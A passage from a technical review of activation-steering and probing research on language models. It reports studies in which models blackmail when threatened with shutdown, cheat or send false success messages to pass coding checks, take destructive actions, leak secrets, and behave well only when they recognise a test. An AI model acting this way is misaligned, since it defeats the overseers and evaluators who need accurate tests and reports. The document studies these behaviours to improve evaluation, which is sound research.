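Despite its small sample, the study shows that steering towards calm reduces blackmail. Blackmail fell from 10 of 15 runs (67%) to 2 (13%), a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The study does not show that steering towards desperation increases blackmail. The rise to 80% is only two more runs, and its 95% interval extends from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 45.

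The random control is also flawed, because the researcher tested it only at strength 2, where it reduced the output to gibberish. That result cannot show how an ordinary disturbance would affect the model's choices. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents' decisions about using tools, marks a comparison as inconclusive when the random control has saturated, or pushed the measure to its limit. A better test would use random vectors scaled, as Raj's were, to cause as much disruption as the real one.

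Only the emotion direction worked, but the researcher applied the two directions at different layers and scales, and either difference could explain that result. The directions also had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so they share more than half of their squared length. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model's emotional state controls blackmail and its readable decision does not.

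### Gemma-2-2B: one vector, opposite effects

The second study tested cheating in a model of 2 billion parameters. The prompt says that seven attempts at a coding task have failed and that the developers will shut the model down if the eighth fails too. Each scenario offers a different way to cheat. The researcher steered with a combined "calm and confident" vector, at a dose of 15% of the activations' typical length:

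| Way to cheat | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy the answer from a saved file | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false success message to a checking service | Not reported | 56% | 43% |

In the first scenario, cheating was 40 points higher when the vector was added than when it was subtracted, with an interval from about 25 to 55. In the second, adding the same vector cut cheating by 38 points. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the scenario, and the rise in the first conflicts with Anthropic's finding that calm reduces cheating.

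A vector built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions, rather than emotions, also increased cheating. With its "calm" component removed, it raised the cheating rate from 20% to 72% in one version of the third scenario. It had no effect in a fourth scenario, where cheating meant adding a false record to a database.

The absolute rates are doubtful because the language models that judged the responses often disagreed. In one batch of unsteered responses to the first scenario, one judge labeled 80% as cheating and another labeled 33%. Comparisons between conditions scored by the same judge are less affected.

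### Holding out whole conditions

The same study shows that a probe can pass a test on held-out data and still fail on new conditions. The researcher trained probes to predict cheating from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The data covered 17 conditions, each a combination of scenario and steering. The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when single responses were held out, but fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing, when a whole condition was held out.

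Responses in the same condition share a scenario and a steering setting, so the model's activations before it starts writing reveal the condition. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions. A probe can therefore score well by identifying the condition and predicting its usual cheating rate for every response, without detecting any difference between cheating and non-cheating responses within a condition.

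The published rates imply that a probe that relied only on the condition would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 if every condition had the same number of responses. Guessing would score 0.5 and the average score is about 0.85, so this shortcut could account for most of the improvement over guessing. The rest could come from signals specific to certain conditions, or from differences in the labels used for the two calculations.

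Probes for how the model framed its task, such as whether it rationalised its actions, still scored 0.65 to 0.80 on the stricter test, which held out whole conditions. However, the judges agreed poorly on the labels for these probes.

Holding out single items is too lenient a test when items come in groups that share a recognisable feature and a typical outcome. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), which studies why agents take actions that they judge unsafe, avoids this by keeping each family of scenarios on one side of the split. One of its splits uses nine families for training and three for testing. *Before Retrieval Begins* also groups its data by behaviour when choosing a layer, then freezes the direction and its random control before generating responses for the held-out group.

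The same rule applies to steering effects. A researcher who developed the "calm and confident" vector on the first cheating scenario could use any number of new responses to that scenario to confirm that the vector increases cheating. They would have to test it on the second scenario to find that it can also reduce cheating.

### From a causal effect to ordinary use

Anthropic argues for the stronger reading, that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning internal representations of emotion concepts that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence people's. The claim does not require the model to feel anything. Three results together support it. The vectors become active in situations where a person might feel the emotion, "desperate" activation peaks near the decision to blackmail or cheat, and steering changes the behaviour in the expected direction.

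A later experiment provides some of the evidence that the blackmail test lacks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's testing, Anthropic describes cutting off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. An earlier version of Mythos then continued from that point. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects.

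In unsteered sessions, activation along the positive emotion directions was higher before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think in otherwise similar sessions, and activation along the negative directions was lower. This matches the steering results, which makes it more plausible that the directions affect behavior in ordinary use. But it is still a correlation, since something else in the session could both raise positive activation and lead to a destructive action.

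*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the model may instead represent the situation itself, such as an agent running out of options, and that the emotion vectors may pick this up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris notes that steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect on Mythos as steering towards paranoia, an emotion. Both might put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. The authorisation vector in Gemma-2-2B also fits this account, since it represents a circumstance rather than a feeling.

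Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should have produced visibly desperate text. This argument is weaker, because a representation can influence which action a model takes without affecting its tone.

Peiris suggests separating the two accounts by using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned features, on the coding tasks. If features linked to reward hacking became active before or together with the "desperate" vector, Peiris would interpret desperation as a by-product of the situation. The timing would suggest this but not prove it, because an earlier signal need not cause a later one.

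Ablation would be a more direct test. Researchers could remove the "desperate" component from unsteered runs and see whether blackmail and cheating fall. The model should stay coherent, and removing another unpleasant emotion should have less effect. They could also keep the deadline and the failed attempts in the prompt but set the "desperate" component to the level typical of a relaxed task. If cheating continued at the same rate, the situation would be causing it through something other than that component. Both tests should use scenarios that weren't used to choose the vector or the steering strength, and researchers should decide in advance the minimum reduction that would count as evidence.

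Goldenberg and Gross object to calling the representations emotions. They argue that fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, whereas the vectors only alter what Claude writes, so the vectors are better described as representations of emotional concepts. This objection doesn't settle whether the representations affect what the model does, because a model could use the concept of desperation when it chooses an action without having anything like an emotion. Researchers could test part of the objection by measuring whether the "desperate" vector narrows what later layers attend to.

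## Steering against evaluation awareness, and controls that are not neutral

The blackmail rates in the previous section apply to ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. Many recent models remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks staged, and they may behave well for that reason. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes it as an important limitation of its own sabotage tests.

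A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so evaluators want to know whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test. One way to check is to change the prompt. METR, which tests AI models, planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. Ivanov quotes METR as reporting that GPT-5 refused more often when the label named a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, although its final answers rarely mentioned the label. But staged scenarios contain many cues that they are tests, and an evaluator cannot easily remove them all.

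Evaluators can steer a model by subtracting a vector for "this is a test" from its activations, then check whether misconduct becomes more common. An increase shows that the model's good conduct depended on recognising the test, provided the vector changes nothing else that affects conduct.

### From 0% to about 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it also recognised tests more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes steering experiments that tested whether the two were connected. Some vectors came from contrast pairs, such as a statement that the following scenario is real and a statement that it is fictional. Others came from sparse autoencoder features.

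According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. The misconduct rate was about 8% with one evaluation vector subtracted.

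If each rate came from 100 runs, the 95% interval for a rise from 0% to 8% would be about 3 to 15 percentage points, which is enough to make the original 0% misleading. But misconduct rose only in some cases, so 8% is probably nearer the top of the results than the middle.

The pattern did not hold in the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic inhibited the same kind of representation, the model mentioned tests less often, but its misconduct hardly changed. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the scenarios it staged to tempt the models, so Opus may have learned to behave well without first recognising a test. The steering may also have been too weak, because the researchers applied it only at a middle layer and the model still mentioned tests in some runs.

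The effect returned in a later model, Claude Mythos. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that suppressing evaluation-awareness directions increased misconduct, especially cooperation with human misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors.

Counting such mentions is an incomplete check on the steering, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no mentions in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on similar scenarios. A vector might remove the mentions but not the recognition. Misconduct would then stay low, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model behaves well even when it doesn't recognise the test. For this reason, Anthropic now also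 looks for unspoken awareness in the activations.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain in advance. A model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it processes the request as a test with no real consequences. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several reasoning models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effect on compliance differed between models.

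### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real, so the 8% can't be compared with a true rate. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing how a model would behave differently in tests and training it to do so.

First they continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents about the model. One set described it as writing Python type hints (optional notes in code stating what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. The other described it as able to recognise a particular cue that always means it is being tested. They then used expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own successful outputs, to make it write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished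 model wrote them more often in evaluation than in deployment contexts. Steering suppressed this difference, so that the model behaved during evaluation as it would in deployment.

Hua and colleagues built their vector from the original model, before any of this training. That model had no rule connecting tests with type hints, so the vector could not contain one. The vector could still affect type hints in other ways, for example by making the code more casual. Steering the original model with the same vector would measure any such side effect, because that model has no rule to switch off.

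The experiment is a positive control for the method because it shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour in at least one model whose deployment behaviour is already known. It is less clear how far this extends to other models. A model trained on documents about how it behaves in tests may represent tests more explicitly than one that became cautious through ordinary training. Type hints are also harmless, and a vector that suppresses a coding habit may not reveal a hidden willingness to blackmail.

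### GLM-5 and the book on the shelf

UK AISI (2026) replicated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, using a blackmail scenario like the ones described earlier. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the team added each vector at all layers at once and monitored mathematics and tool-use scores for signs of damage.

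Some of the vectors came from texts describing an evaluation and texts describing a deployment. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to either. In one pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

The book vector changed blackmail about as much as an evaluation vector did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, GLM-5 never blackmailed and often said it was in an evaluation. Smith gives no rates or numbers of runs, so the two vectors' effects could differ considerably. Still, a control that can take a model from typically blackmailing to never doing so is not neutral.

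The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real evaluation gaming, and other evidence supports this view. In separate work, UK AISI found signs that GLM-5 games staged temptations, and METR changed GPT-5's refusals with a label and no steering. The book vector also fits this view, because it changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test as well as how often it blackmailed. If blackmail falls whenever awareness rises, whatever causes the rise, then awareness may control the blackmail rate.

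The alternative is that evaluation vectors affect blackmail by some other route, and the book vector makes this hard to dismiss. One of the team's findings supports it. A single vector could make GLM-5 mention tests less often and also make it misbehave less in the runs where it did not mention one. An overall blackmail rate mixes these two changes, as some invented numbers show:

| | Runs that mention a test | Blackmail in those runs | Blackmail in other runs | Overall blackmail |
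|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 5% | 40% | 19% |
| Steered | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |

The overall rate rises by 6 points, but blackmail falls by 10 points in the runs without a mention. The overall rise alone could be mistaken for hidden misconduct being revealed. Comparing only the runs without a mention is also inconclusive, because steering changes which runs are in that group. An evaluator therefore has to report all three columns as well as the total.

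The team also tried vectors for what a test measures, such as safety or capability, without stopping the model from recognising that it was in a test. Preliminary results suggest that these vectors work at least as well as ones that suppress evaluation awareness, but they would need the same controls.

### Why a bookshelf can affect blackmail

Opposite effects from opposite signs may look like evidence that a vector has the right meaning, but nearly any vector can produce them. For a small dose α, steering changes a score f by approximately

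α(g·v)

where g is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises f fastest. Reversing the sign of α reverses the effect. Any vector that is not perpendicular to g will therefore raise the score at one sign and lower it at the other, whatever sentences it came from.

The effect can be large when the model's decision is close. A push of two logits raises a 50% blackmail rate to 88%, or lowers it to 12% if the sign is reversed.

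Vectors built from sentences may have larger effects than random vectors, because the difference between two sentences' activations lies along directions in which the model's activations vary. If so, the bookshelf pair is a stricter control than a random vector of the same length, much as Raj's shuffled examples were.

At larger doses, the change stops being proportional to the dose, and part of it no longer depends on the sign. A simple formula for the effect in percentage points is

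effect = 12α − 4α²

At doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the effects are +8, +8, 0 and −16. A researcher who tested only one dose could therefore report that the vector increases the behaviour, decreases it or has no effect. The GLM-5 team also found effects that do not rise steadily with dose, and this is one way such effects can arise.

Testing both signs lets us separate the two parts. Half the difference between the effects at +α and −α is the directional part, 12α in this example. The average of the two effects is the common part, −4α², which is the same for both signs.

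The common part of the effect may include more than damage to the text. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* describes models that can report a disturbance in their own activations, and random vectors and noise can also trigger these reports. A model that detects a disturbance might treat its situation as unusual, and so perhaps as a test. That could change its behavior under both positive and negative steering, but it would not explain why the two shelves had opposite effects.

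### When a random direction moves the outcome by 6.58 points

Even if a control has an effect, researchers can measure how much larger the target vector's effect is. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* provides the numbers for a worked example. Its researchers had OLMo 3.1 32B write long stories and used a language model to list the main events in each. An event is social if it changes the relations between characters, for instance through an alliance or a conflict.

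The researchers trained a probe to predict, at the end of one event, whether the next would be social. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction while the model wrote new stories. As a control they added one random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. Each condition had 100 stories, matched by random seed. These are the results at the second-highest of six doses, with 95% intervals:

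| Condition | Social events | Change from unsteered (points) | Change from random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.5% | – | – |
| Random vector | 32.9% | −6.58 (−11.16 to −1.92) | – |
| Direction added | 56.6% | +17.13 (12.45 to 21.88) | +23.70 (18.73 to 28.56) |
| Direction subtracted | 15.1% | −24.36 (−28.89 to −19.84) | −17.78 (−21.85 to −13.63) |

The random vector lowered the share of social events, so comparing with it makes the upward effect larger and the downward effect smaller. The right comparison depends on why the random vector had an effect. If any disturbance of this size makes stories less social, the last column gives the fairer comparison. If this particular vector happened to point away from social events, subtracting it would have raised their share, and comparing with it overstates the upward effect. The researchers added the random vector but never subtracted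 it, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

A cautious reader can use the smaller increase, +17.13 points from the unsteered stories, and the smaller decrease, −17.78 points from the random ones. Both intervals lie entirely beyond 10 points, so the direction would meet a 10-point minimum on either comparison. At half this dose, the choice of baseline determines whether the effect of adding the direction is significant. The share rose by a significant 6.65 points over the random stories (interval 1.91 to 11.14), but the 3.60-point rise over the unsteered ones (interval −1.28 to 8.52) was not significant.

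The two signs also show what went wrong in Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers tried in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. The probe predicted social events about as well in Gemma as in OLMo. The table splits the changes from the unsteered stories into their directional and common parts:

| Model and dose | Added | Subtracted | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
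| OLMo, 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | 29.4 | −3.3 |
| Gemma, 8 | −11.7 | −13.9 | 1.1 | −12.8 |
| Gemma, 16 | −23.7 | −23.7 | 0.0 | −23.7 |

Nearly all of the effect depends on the sign in OLMo, but almost none does in Gemma, because both adding and subtracting the vector ruined the stories. At a dose of 16, every steered Gemma story was incoherent and contained no events. A researcher who had only subtracted the vector in Gemma could have reported a strong effect in the intended direction.

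The larger OLMo experiment is not an independent replication of the pilot, because the researchers chose OLMo after the pilot had worked there, and 30 of the 100 seeds are the pilot's. The direction also affects more than social events. Adding it reduced events inside a character's mind by 7 points and events in the physical world by 10. An event can be of more than one type, so the rise in social events did not force these reductions.

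### Many controls instead of one

The narrow intervals in the OLMo table reflect variation between stories but not variation between random vectors, which can't be estimated from a single vector. A direction no better than random would beat a single random control half the time.

With several control vectors, a researcher can rank the target among them, much as Raj compared each vector with 20 null vectors. Because the sign of a control is arbitrary, the ranking should ignore signs and use the size of each effect. If m controls are available and r of them do at least as well as the target, the p-value is

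(r + 1)/(m + 1)

If three of 19 vectors built from unrelated sentence pairs changed the blackmail rate at least as much as an evaluation vector did, the p-value would be (3 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.20, even if the confidence interval for the evaluation vector's effect were far from zero.

The researcher should also report the target's effect minus the average control effect, because a rank does not show the size of the advantage. The interval for this difference should cover variation in both prompts and vectors. Suppose 20 random vectors had effects on OLMo's stories that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The effect of another random vector would then fall within about 14 points of zero 95% of the time. The effects of +17 and −24 would stand out against that range, but neither would if the standard deviation were 15 points.

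For a fixed number of runs, it is better to use many controls with few runs each. Say that control effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the behaviour occurs about half the time, and there is money for 1,000 control runs. The standard error of the average control rate is

√(10²/m + 50²/1000)

or 7.2 points with two vectors of 500 runs each, and 2.1 points with 50 vectors of 20 runs each. More runs on the same two vectors would hardly help.

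The controls should have the same layers, length, number of pairs and, where possible, method of construction as the target vector, and differ only in meaning. Vectors built from unrelated sentence pairs meet this standard better than vectors of random numbers do. They test whether the target outperforms an arbitrary contrast, whereas Xu and Sun's rival vectors test whether it outperforms a closely related one.

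If an evaluation vector has no larger effect than its controls, that does not show evaluation awareness is harmless, because the controls may have accidentally changed the model's recognition that it is being evaluated, as the book vector perhaps did. To conclude that awareness has little effect, an evaluator would need evidence that the vector suppressed it and an equivalence test on the difference.

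### A grading vector that contained two contrasts

A steering vector can beat its controls and still combine several things under one name. Researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts about grading. In one pair, a script checks whether the answer matches the correct one in one prompt, and a person rates the answer's quality in the other. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a death in a fictional company. In text adventure games, it made the model kill and seek power more often but deceive less.

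These prompts differ in who grades the answer, a machine or a human, and also in what counts, correctness or general quality. A commenter separated the two by writing all four combinations. If M and H stand for machine and human, and C and Q for correctness and quality, the two directions are

grader = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2

and their sum is MC − HQ, the contrast in the example. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the grader direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so it was slightly closer to "correctness rather than quality" than to "machine rather than human".

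The commenter then removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what was left. The table gives the results of steering away from the automated grader and towards it at equal strengths. The reward-hacking gap compares the score under a task's stated grading rule with the general quality of the answer.

| Vector | Causes a death | Leaks secrets | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
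| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 |
| Grader only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 |
| Criterion only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 |
| One random vector | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 |

The effect on reward hacking came mostly from the grader, and the effect on leaking came mostly from the criterion. Both parts affected the scenario with a death.

The random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the original vector. The random vector's sign is arbitrary, so the comparison uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per condition. If so, the 12-point difference has an interval from about −10 to 34, and the original vector's effect on leaking is not clearly larger than the random vector's. The original vector changed the rate of causing a death by 70 points, well above the random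 vector's 18.

The original researchers also compared prompts about a human grader with prompts that did not mention grading. Steering towards the human grader reduced misconduct, but steering away did not increase it. The increase with their first vector therefore seems to come from adding the automated grader rather than from removing the human one.

In the commenter's personality tests, the two parts of the original vector had opposite effects on the Machiavellianism score. The unsteered model scored 34 out of 100, and steering towards the automated grader with the original vector left the score at 34. The grader part alone raised it to 44, and the criterion part alone lowered it to 27. The random vector also lowered it, to 31, so the rise is better supported than the fall.

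## Directions that can be read but do not change behaviour when steered

Some directions that a probe reads almost perfectly have little effect when researchers steer with them. Others change a probe's score or the wording of a response but not the behaviour they were meant to change. Neither result alone shows that the model doesn't use the direction, because a steering test can fail for several other reasons.

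### Three findings called decodable

Steering studies that report a property as decodable usually rely on a probe's score on unsteered activations, which shows that the information is present before steering. This score can be so uniformly high that it is of little use. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports AUROCs of about 0.9 or more for harmful prompts at the earliest training checkpoints, including some near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. *I built a public arena where people attack a pro human* reports perfect separation on held-out data at all five layers tested, so the probe's score could not be used to choose which layer to steer.

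Researchers may also steer the model, run the probe again and find that its reading has shifted. Adding the vector produces this shift almost automatically.

Finally, a classifier may be able to tell steered responses from unsteered ones, but the difference it detects could be length, formatting or a preference for one answer letter. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from multiple-choice medical questions. In reruns of three conditions, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers and pushed them towards one option. A classifier might detect that shift from the answer letters alone, even though the model did not get better at answering the questions.

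### Why steering shifts its own reading

Suppose the reading is the projection of the activation h on the steering vector v. After steering, it is

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. In the earlier example with h = (3, 4), v = (2, 0) and a dose of 1.5, the reading rises from 6 to 12. The increase of α‖v‖² is the same for every input, whatever v represents. A random vector raises its own projection in the same way.

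A separately trained probe with weights w is only a little more independent of the steering vector v. Adding αv shifts the probe's reading by α(w·v), and w·v is usually positive if researchers built both to capture the same concept. Taking the reading a few layers later doesn't remove the problem, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. Ablation has the same problem in reverse, because it sets the projection onto v to zero by definition.

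A shifted reading is still worth checking for because it confirms that the software added the vector at the right layer and positions, which rules out one explanation for a null result. It does not show whether later layers respond to the change.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the reading and the behaviour side by side. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true, then removed sets of 16 sparse autoencoder features from its activations:

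| Features removed | Relative shift in the probe's reading | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the reading, counting how active each feature is | 0.40 | 17.6% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| Highly ranked for both the probe and influence on the answer | 0.05 | 12.1% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.8% |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the features ranked highly on both lists, but it flipped half as many answers. The features in the top row had the largest effect on both measures. Still, a researcher who saw only the readings would have ranked the middle two rows in the wrong order for their effect on answers.

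A better check takes the reading from the model's output. Modgil steered networks that encode and reconstruct fluid flows, fed each steered flow back into the encoder, and required the new reading to correlate with the intended change at 0.9 or higher. With a language model, researchers could give the steered text to an unsteered copy and run the probe there. The second run doesn't include the added vector, so any shift in the reading must come from the text.

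### Medical answers: a readable failure that steering did not fix

Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu labels a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of ten attempts at the same question were correct.

A probe classified wrong answers as overthinking or not with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking". It found only 34% of the overthinking cases. Its AUROC was 0.672, so the property can be decoded, but only weakly.

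Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions, using 29 combinations of direction, layer and dose. In the main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4). Liu had set an equivalence margin of 2.5 points, half of what Liu considered the smallest clinically important difference. The 90% interval (−2.4 to 2.0) falls inside this margin, so any effect of this setting is too small to matter by that standard.

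Even with a true effect of zero, the equivalence test would pass only about 20% of the time, because the interval is so wide that the estimate has to land within about 0.3 points of zero. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 3,100 questions. Several other settings gave gains of up to 1.6 points, and an interval of the same width around 1.6 would extend well past the margin.

Liu argues that the 29 results are far stronger evidence together than individually, and estimates that if the true effect were 2.5 points or more, the chance of all 29 being near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. That estimate assumes the results are independent, but the settings share a model, a set of questions and many closely related vectors, so the results are better read as a consistent pattern than as 29 separate confirmations.

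Liu also tested whether steering helped most on the questions where the probe was most confident, and found a correlation of −0.002. If this covers all 1,273 questions, the 95% interval is about −0.06 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very weak relationship. Noise in the individual outcomes would weaken any real correlation, but a correlation should still have been visible if the probe had identified the answers steering could fix.

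Even so, the model may use the direction. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.010), while ablating ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. With only ten controls, the rank test from the previous section cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, so this comparison is inconclusive. Liu's abstract calls the ablation LEACE, the name of a more elaborate erasure method, but the experiment removed only the difference between the two group means.

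Liu attributes this to overlap between the failure signal and what the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the vector lies along a direction shared by every type of wrong answer studied, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu acknowledges that the results are equally consistent with the direction itself being necessary for correct reasoning.

Timing may also explain why steering did not change behaviour. The probe read activations after the response had ended. A similar probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The failure may therefore develop during the reasoning, in which case adding the same vector every time is a poor way to correct it. A small trained network that adjusted each activation differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), but this p-value is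 not corrected for the many interventions Liu tried.

A related probe on the activations still predicted whether each answer was correct, and discarding the 40% of answers it rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points.

### Wagers after paper losses and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is only on paper and less after a loss they have settled, which economists call the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either open or settled. The direction separated open from settled outcomes on held-out prompts, including a new set written by another language model.

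They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. At a dose of 50, steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7.2 francs and steering towards "open" raised it by 11.8. Most of this small change did not depend on the direction's sign, because the effect common to both is about 9.5 francs and the directional effect is about −2.3.

The median change was zero at every dose, but this does not rule out an effect, because steering could have raised 40% of the wagers by 100 francs each and still left the median change at zero. The average changes are more informative, and none exceeded 16 francs. But Walsh and Barkett did not test them against a stated minimum effect, so the result is closer to finding no sign of an effect than to showing that any effect is too small to matter.

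The measurement also had problems. The prompts asked for exactly two whole numbers, but at a dose of −50, 222 of the 648 responses (34%) did not follow this format. As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as realised or paper. Steering in one direction raised the share labelled "realised" from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12.0%. The vector can therefore influence the label slightly, but the unsteered model labelled only 52% of outcomes correctly, so its labels barely reflected a distinction that a probe could detect well.

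Steering may have had little to change. When Walsh and Barkett prompted a range of models without steering, larger settled losses led to higher wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. Within matched pairs of Gemma prompts, the difference in the reading correlated only weakly with the difference in the wager (0.07).

### A truth direction and a thousand false answers

The truth-probe study *The Truth Was Never Gone* bounds its null result much more tightly. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After this training, Gemma 2 9B always gave rivals a false answer, yet a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

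Steering along that probe's direction at the small doses described earlier produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any dose. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is 0.003. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 0.3 percentage points. The researcher applies it to each condition separately. There were eight conditions, and a bound that covers all of them at once would be about 0.5 points.

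Small doses do not fully explain Gemma's result. At doses up to 1.35 times the typical length of the activations, the count of truthful answers stayed at zero except at the largest negative dose, where it reached 2 in 1,000. But Gemma gave no truthful answers before steering, so steering may have reduced a very large lead for the false answer without reversing it, as it did with Phi-4's signs. Qwen 2.5 14B also started at zero, and the corresponding direction raised its truthful rate to 56.9% on trials where the bit was 1, but at a dose of 2.18 times the typical length, which is higher than any tested in Gemma.

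The direction had more room to change answers in a version of Gemma that was only instructed to lie. On trials where the bit was 1, steering with it moved the rate of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%. Steering with a second direction, from a probe trained only on conversations with allies, moved the rate between 16.1% and 92.9%. The second direction had a larger effect even though its probe was worse at detecting the truth. By the final layer, that probe ranked the true bits almost exactly backwards in conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.015.

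Neither direction controlled whether the model answered honestly. A push towards answering "1" looks like honesty when the true bit is 1, but when the bit was 0, steering with the better probe's direction never produced a truthful answer.

The researcher also ablated the direction and found no change in behaviour. A newly trained probe still recovered the bit perfectly from the ablated activations, so the ablation had not removed the information, and the researcher did not conclude that the model ignored the bit. The plan required the new probe's score to fall to 0.600 or lower before a null result could count as evidence.

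### Fluid flows: from a readable direction to a sealed test

In early, exploratory work on fluid flow, Modgil found that a network's design can make a readable direction ineffective for steering. Modgil trained a probe for spectral shape, which describes how a flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls. The probe's readings correlated with the true values at 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the encoded flow along the probe's direction barely changed the reconstruction. The correlation was 0.96 even with an untrained encoder, so training contributed little to the readability.

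Modgil then redesigned the network so that a small code could adjust the spectral shape of the reconstructed flow, while the decoder's other input carried only a distorted copy of that shape. In the preregistered test mentioned earlier, a direction counted only if it moved the output by at least 0.2 logarithmic units per unit of dose, changed it steadily and kept the flows realistic. The software kept the test data sealed until the final evaluation. Three of five newly trained networks had a working shape control, one short of the four required, and Modgil reported the hypothesis as partially supported.

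With only five networks, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 15% to 95%. A fourth network's direction had a strong enough effect but produced unrealistic flows on one of the two test sets, so the effect was more reliable than the success count indicates.

In three control networks, the decoder's other input kept an undistorted copy of the shape, and shape control failed in all three. Their directions moved the output by only 0.02 to 0.10 units, compared with 0.33 to 0.46 in the three networks where control worked. The decoder could apparently take the shape from the intact copy and ignore the code. Modgil built in this redundancy to test its effect, whereas researchers studying language models usually have to infer redundancy after steering fails.

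### Evidence that reading and steering can agree, or differ the other way

*Steerable but Not Decodable* found the opposite mismatch more often. It tested function vectors, which are built by subtracting activations on prompts without worked examples from activations on prompts with them. Adding the result can make a model perform the task without the examples. The study compared steering with the logit lens for 12 tasks in six models, and counted either method as successful if it produced or found the right answer more than 10% of the time:

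| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not | 10 | 1 |

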